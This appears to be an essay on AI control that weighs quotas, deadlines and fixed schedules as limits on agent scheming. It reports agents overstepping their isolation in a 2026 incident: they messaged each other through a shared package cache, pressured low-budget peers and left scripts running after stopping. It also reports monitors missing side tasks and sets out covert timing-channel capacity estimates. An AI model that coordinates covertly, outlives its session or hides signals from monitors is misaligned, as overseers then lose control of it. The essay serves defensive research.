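The strongest monitors almost always caught the more obvious side tasks, which took many visible steps. When GPT-5 was the monitor, it mostly failed in runs where the agent did nearly all of the side task in its reasoning, then wrote a short answer in a notes file. A cap on tool calls would therefore mainly prevent side tasks that a good monitor catches anyway, and would do little against a side task that needs only one action.

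That could change as agents get better at making extra calls look useful. In one run, o3-pro had to copy a certain phrase into a file while working on its main task, getting a secret out of a small model. It tried the phrase as a password, then saved it in its notes as a candidate, and no monitor found this very suspicious. But METR saw few such disguises, and many agents revealed themselves by repeating suspicious actions.

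Extra calls can also help an agent hide work by making the log longer. GPT-4o, as a monitor, overlooked a mathematical puzzle in the middle of a machine-learning task. In 23% of runs, the log was too long for GPT-3.5 Turbo to read, and METR counted those runs as failures to detect anything.

The numbers are rough because about six of the 120 innocent runs determined each threshold, and METR made little effort to get the best performance from either the agents or the monitors. METR found no convincing link between task length and how easily monitors caught the agent. The experiment didn't compare large and small budgets, so it can't show how much a quota would help.

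### Days of budget and a shared cache

The 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows what agents can do with far more time. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the OpenAI agents behind it, which were taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, but they all installed software through the same package store, and some discovered they could leave messages in its cache. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there.

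Some agents had enough budget to run for many days and treated it as a shared resource. One passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and the new agent then directed hundreds of others. Coordinating agents looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that might ruin their own tasks. A few agents submitted their answers and stopped, but left scripts running that would send information to the others.

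The shared storage also outlasted individual agents. On 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the package store, which erased an earlier set of messages. The first new runs that METR reviewed began the next evening, and within about 20 hours agents were leaving messages again. On 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because an outside process ended them, and activity fell sharply. A later group still found the old messages and adopted at least one of the first group's methods.

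Most of this needed no hidden reasoning. Agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside their task, and one justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". Such readable reasoning offers little protection unless someone acts on it in time. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to avoid detection by people, though it relied heavily on AI to search the transcripts and may have missed clearer cases.

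### Delays that carry messages

An agent can also send information by choosing when to make a call. If an observer can tell 16 different delays apart, each delay carries at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so the billing agent's 100 calls could carry up to 400 bits, or 50 characters. Noise lowers the limit to about 2.2 bits per call if the observer misreads a quarter of the delays, each time as one of the other 15 at random.

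Delays are more useful for signalling to another agent or an outside server than for private reasoning. A model has no built-in sense of time, so it can measure its own delays only if the system shows it timestamps. It also needs a way to create delays, such as a command that waits. It is unclear how well current models could do this.

*AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, assumes such leaks cannot be removed completely. Even if timing is controlled, an agent can send information through the length of its output, its choice among acceptable summaries, or whether it makes a call at all. The design instead aims to make these channels slow enough to monitor.

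*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. The program could store the data until the owner next used the program, or write it to a file. It could also encode the data in the customer's bill, or in how heavily it loaded the computer. An agent could leak information in the same ways through its token bill and its demand for computing time.

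Under Lampson's rules, a confined program cannot keep any memory between uses, and it may call another program only if that program is trusted or also confined. The customer must also determine what the program puts into the remaining channels, for instance by fixing the bill in advance. Lampson recognised that enforcing these rules could take a lot of resources, so he suggested a less demanding option for customers who could accept some leakage: limiting how much each channel can carry.

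*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of a US Defense Department standard from the 1980s, classified covert-channel rates above 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It considered rates below one bit per second acceptable in most settings, and recommended that systems be able to audit any channel that could exceed one bit every ten seconds.

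By that standard, the billing agent's timing channel would barely call for an audit, because its 400 bits over an hour come to only 0.11 bits per second. Yet 400 bits can encode 50 characters, which is more than enough for a password.

The government's own 1993 *Covert Channel Analysis Guideline* acknowledged that the limits had little justification apart from performance losses and the speed of old terminals. The right limit depends on what could leak. At 0.1 bits per second, a 64-bit encryption key leaks in under 11 minutes, so the guideline suggested 0.002 bits per second for a key used for eight hours. It considered even 10,000 bits per second tolerable for a large collection of satellite images, because less than 0.2% of the data would leak in an hour.

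For scheming, the total number of bits an agent can send usually matters more than the rate. At 0.002 bits per second, the billing agent could still send seven bits in an hour, enough to pick one of 128 plans prepared in advance.

### What tighter limits would cost

No published experiment appears to have tested whether quotas, deadlines or fixed schedules reduce scheming. Researchers could repeat METR's side-task test with budgets of 15, 30 and 100 tool calls, and compare how many main and side tasks the agents complete. Until someone does, these limits can be judged only by reasoning about how they work and their drawbacks.

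A quota of 20 calls would remove 80 of the billing agent's 88 spare calls, but it could also stop the repair halfway if the agent found a second bug. The company could let the agent request more calls and explain why, which would at least give a monitor a request to check. One call can start a program that carries out a thousand operations, so the quota must also cover computing time and background programs. According to the 1993 guideline, fixed limits on computing time can also prevent leaks through the bill.

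A deadline stops work that would otherwise continue for days, but it still leaves time for a lot of reasoning. A system that writes 50 tokens a second can write 150,000 tokens in 50 spare minutes. The company could stop the model from writing while a tool runs, but would then lose gains like those reported in *IdleSpec*. It could instead keep the drafts and have a monitor read them, which would preserve those gains but give the monitor more text to check.

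Fixed schedules limit how much information an agent can hide in the timing of its calls. If the system releases at most one call at the start of each minute, an observer learns only whether there was a call in that minute, so an hour carries at most 60 bits instead of 400. Each call would wait half a minute on average, which adds about six minutes to a ten-minute repair with 12 calls. Adding noise can slow the system less. The 1993 guideline describes a system that randomised the clocks its programs could see and lost only 5–6% of its performance.

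Lampson's ban on memory would make agents less useful, because much of their value comes from reusing earlier work. When Lin and colleagues reused the same preparation for ten questions, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5. A milder rule would allow only memory that a monitor can read. Storing everything as text doesn't guarantee that a monitor can read it. In the package cache, the vast majority of the agents' entries were fragments of encoded files, most of them compressed.

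Shutting an agent down as soon as it finishes removes its leftover budget with little loss of useful work. The system also has to stop any programs the agent started and clear any shared storage it could write to. Shutdown on completion alone wouldn't have stopped many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident, because their tasks were impossible. They couldn't finish, so they kept looking for ways to cheat. Agents also need a deadline and a way to report impossible tasks without penalty.
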